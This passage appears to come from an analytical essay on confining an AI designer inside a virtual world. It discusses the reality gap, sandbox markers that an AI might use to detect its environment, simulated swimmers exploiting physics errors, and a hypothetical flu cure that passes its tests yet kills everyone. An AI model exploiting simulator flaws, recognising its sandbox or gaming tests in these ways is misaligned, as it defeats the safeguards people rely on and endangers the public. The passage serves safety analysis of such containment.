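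The reality gap affects designs as well as policies. The critic who asked about computing power also doubted that people could build a virtual world similar enough to the real one for its solutions to work here. The proposer agreed that this could be difficult and would limit what a confined designer could do, but thought such a designer could still be useful, because plenty of engineering requires no more explicit physics than people already have. The critic answered that people also rely on a great deal of common sense when they design things, which they would struggle to put into words and which does not carry over into a virtual world by default. The evolved swimmers that drew energy from errors in the simulated physics are an example of design without common sense.

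A bridge designed in a toy world can fail in two ways. It might stand only if every beam is exactly the specified length, which testing in many slightly different simulators would expose. It might also need bolts that no spanner can reach, because the toy world assembles bridges without spanners. Varying the simulator would not expose this second flaw if every version leaves out the same constraint.

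Both problems are smallest for software, since a program that sorts a list correctly in a sandbox will sort it correctly elsewhere. But software sandboxes also most resemble the environment outside them, so they would be the hardest to give a marker that an AI could use to identify where it is.

People may also have to sift the output. *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* suggests giving a confined AI a library of possible drugs and a protein site for them to bind to. Some of the drugs it chose would bind only in the model. If chemists tested the top thousand, they would probably find one that worked or learn that their model was badly wrong. Testing so many candidates is reasonable for drugs, which chemists can test in a dish, but much less practical for bridges.

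Other designs are dangerous in ways that a test might miss. In another of the proposal's examples, people give the AI detailed models of biology and epidemics and ask it to cure the flu. It designs a virus that rewrites people's DNA and makes them almost immune. The virus passes its tests and is released, and a few years later it eliminates the flu by killing everyone. The AI's goal did not concern the real world, and it was not trying to harm anyone there. Engineers could have the model count deaths, but checks like this only cover harms they have thought of. The proposal recommends making the virtual world very different from the real one, so that a solution has fewer hidden ways of working. But the more the two worlds differ, the less likely the solution is to work in the real one.
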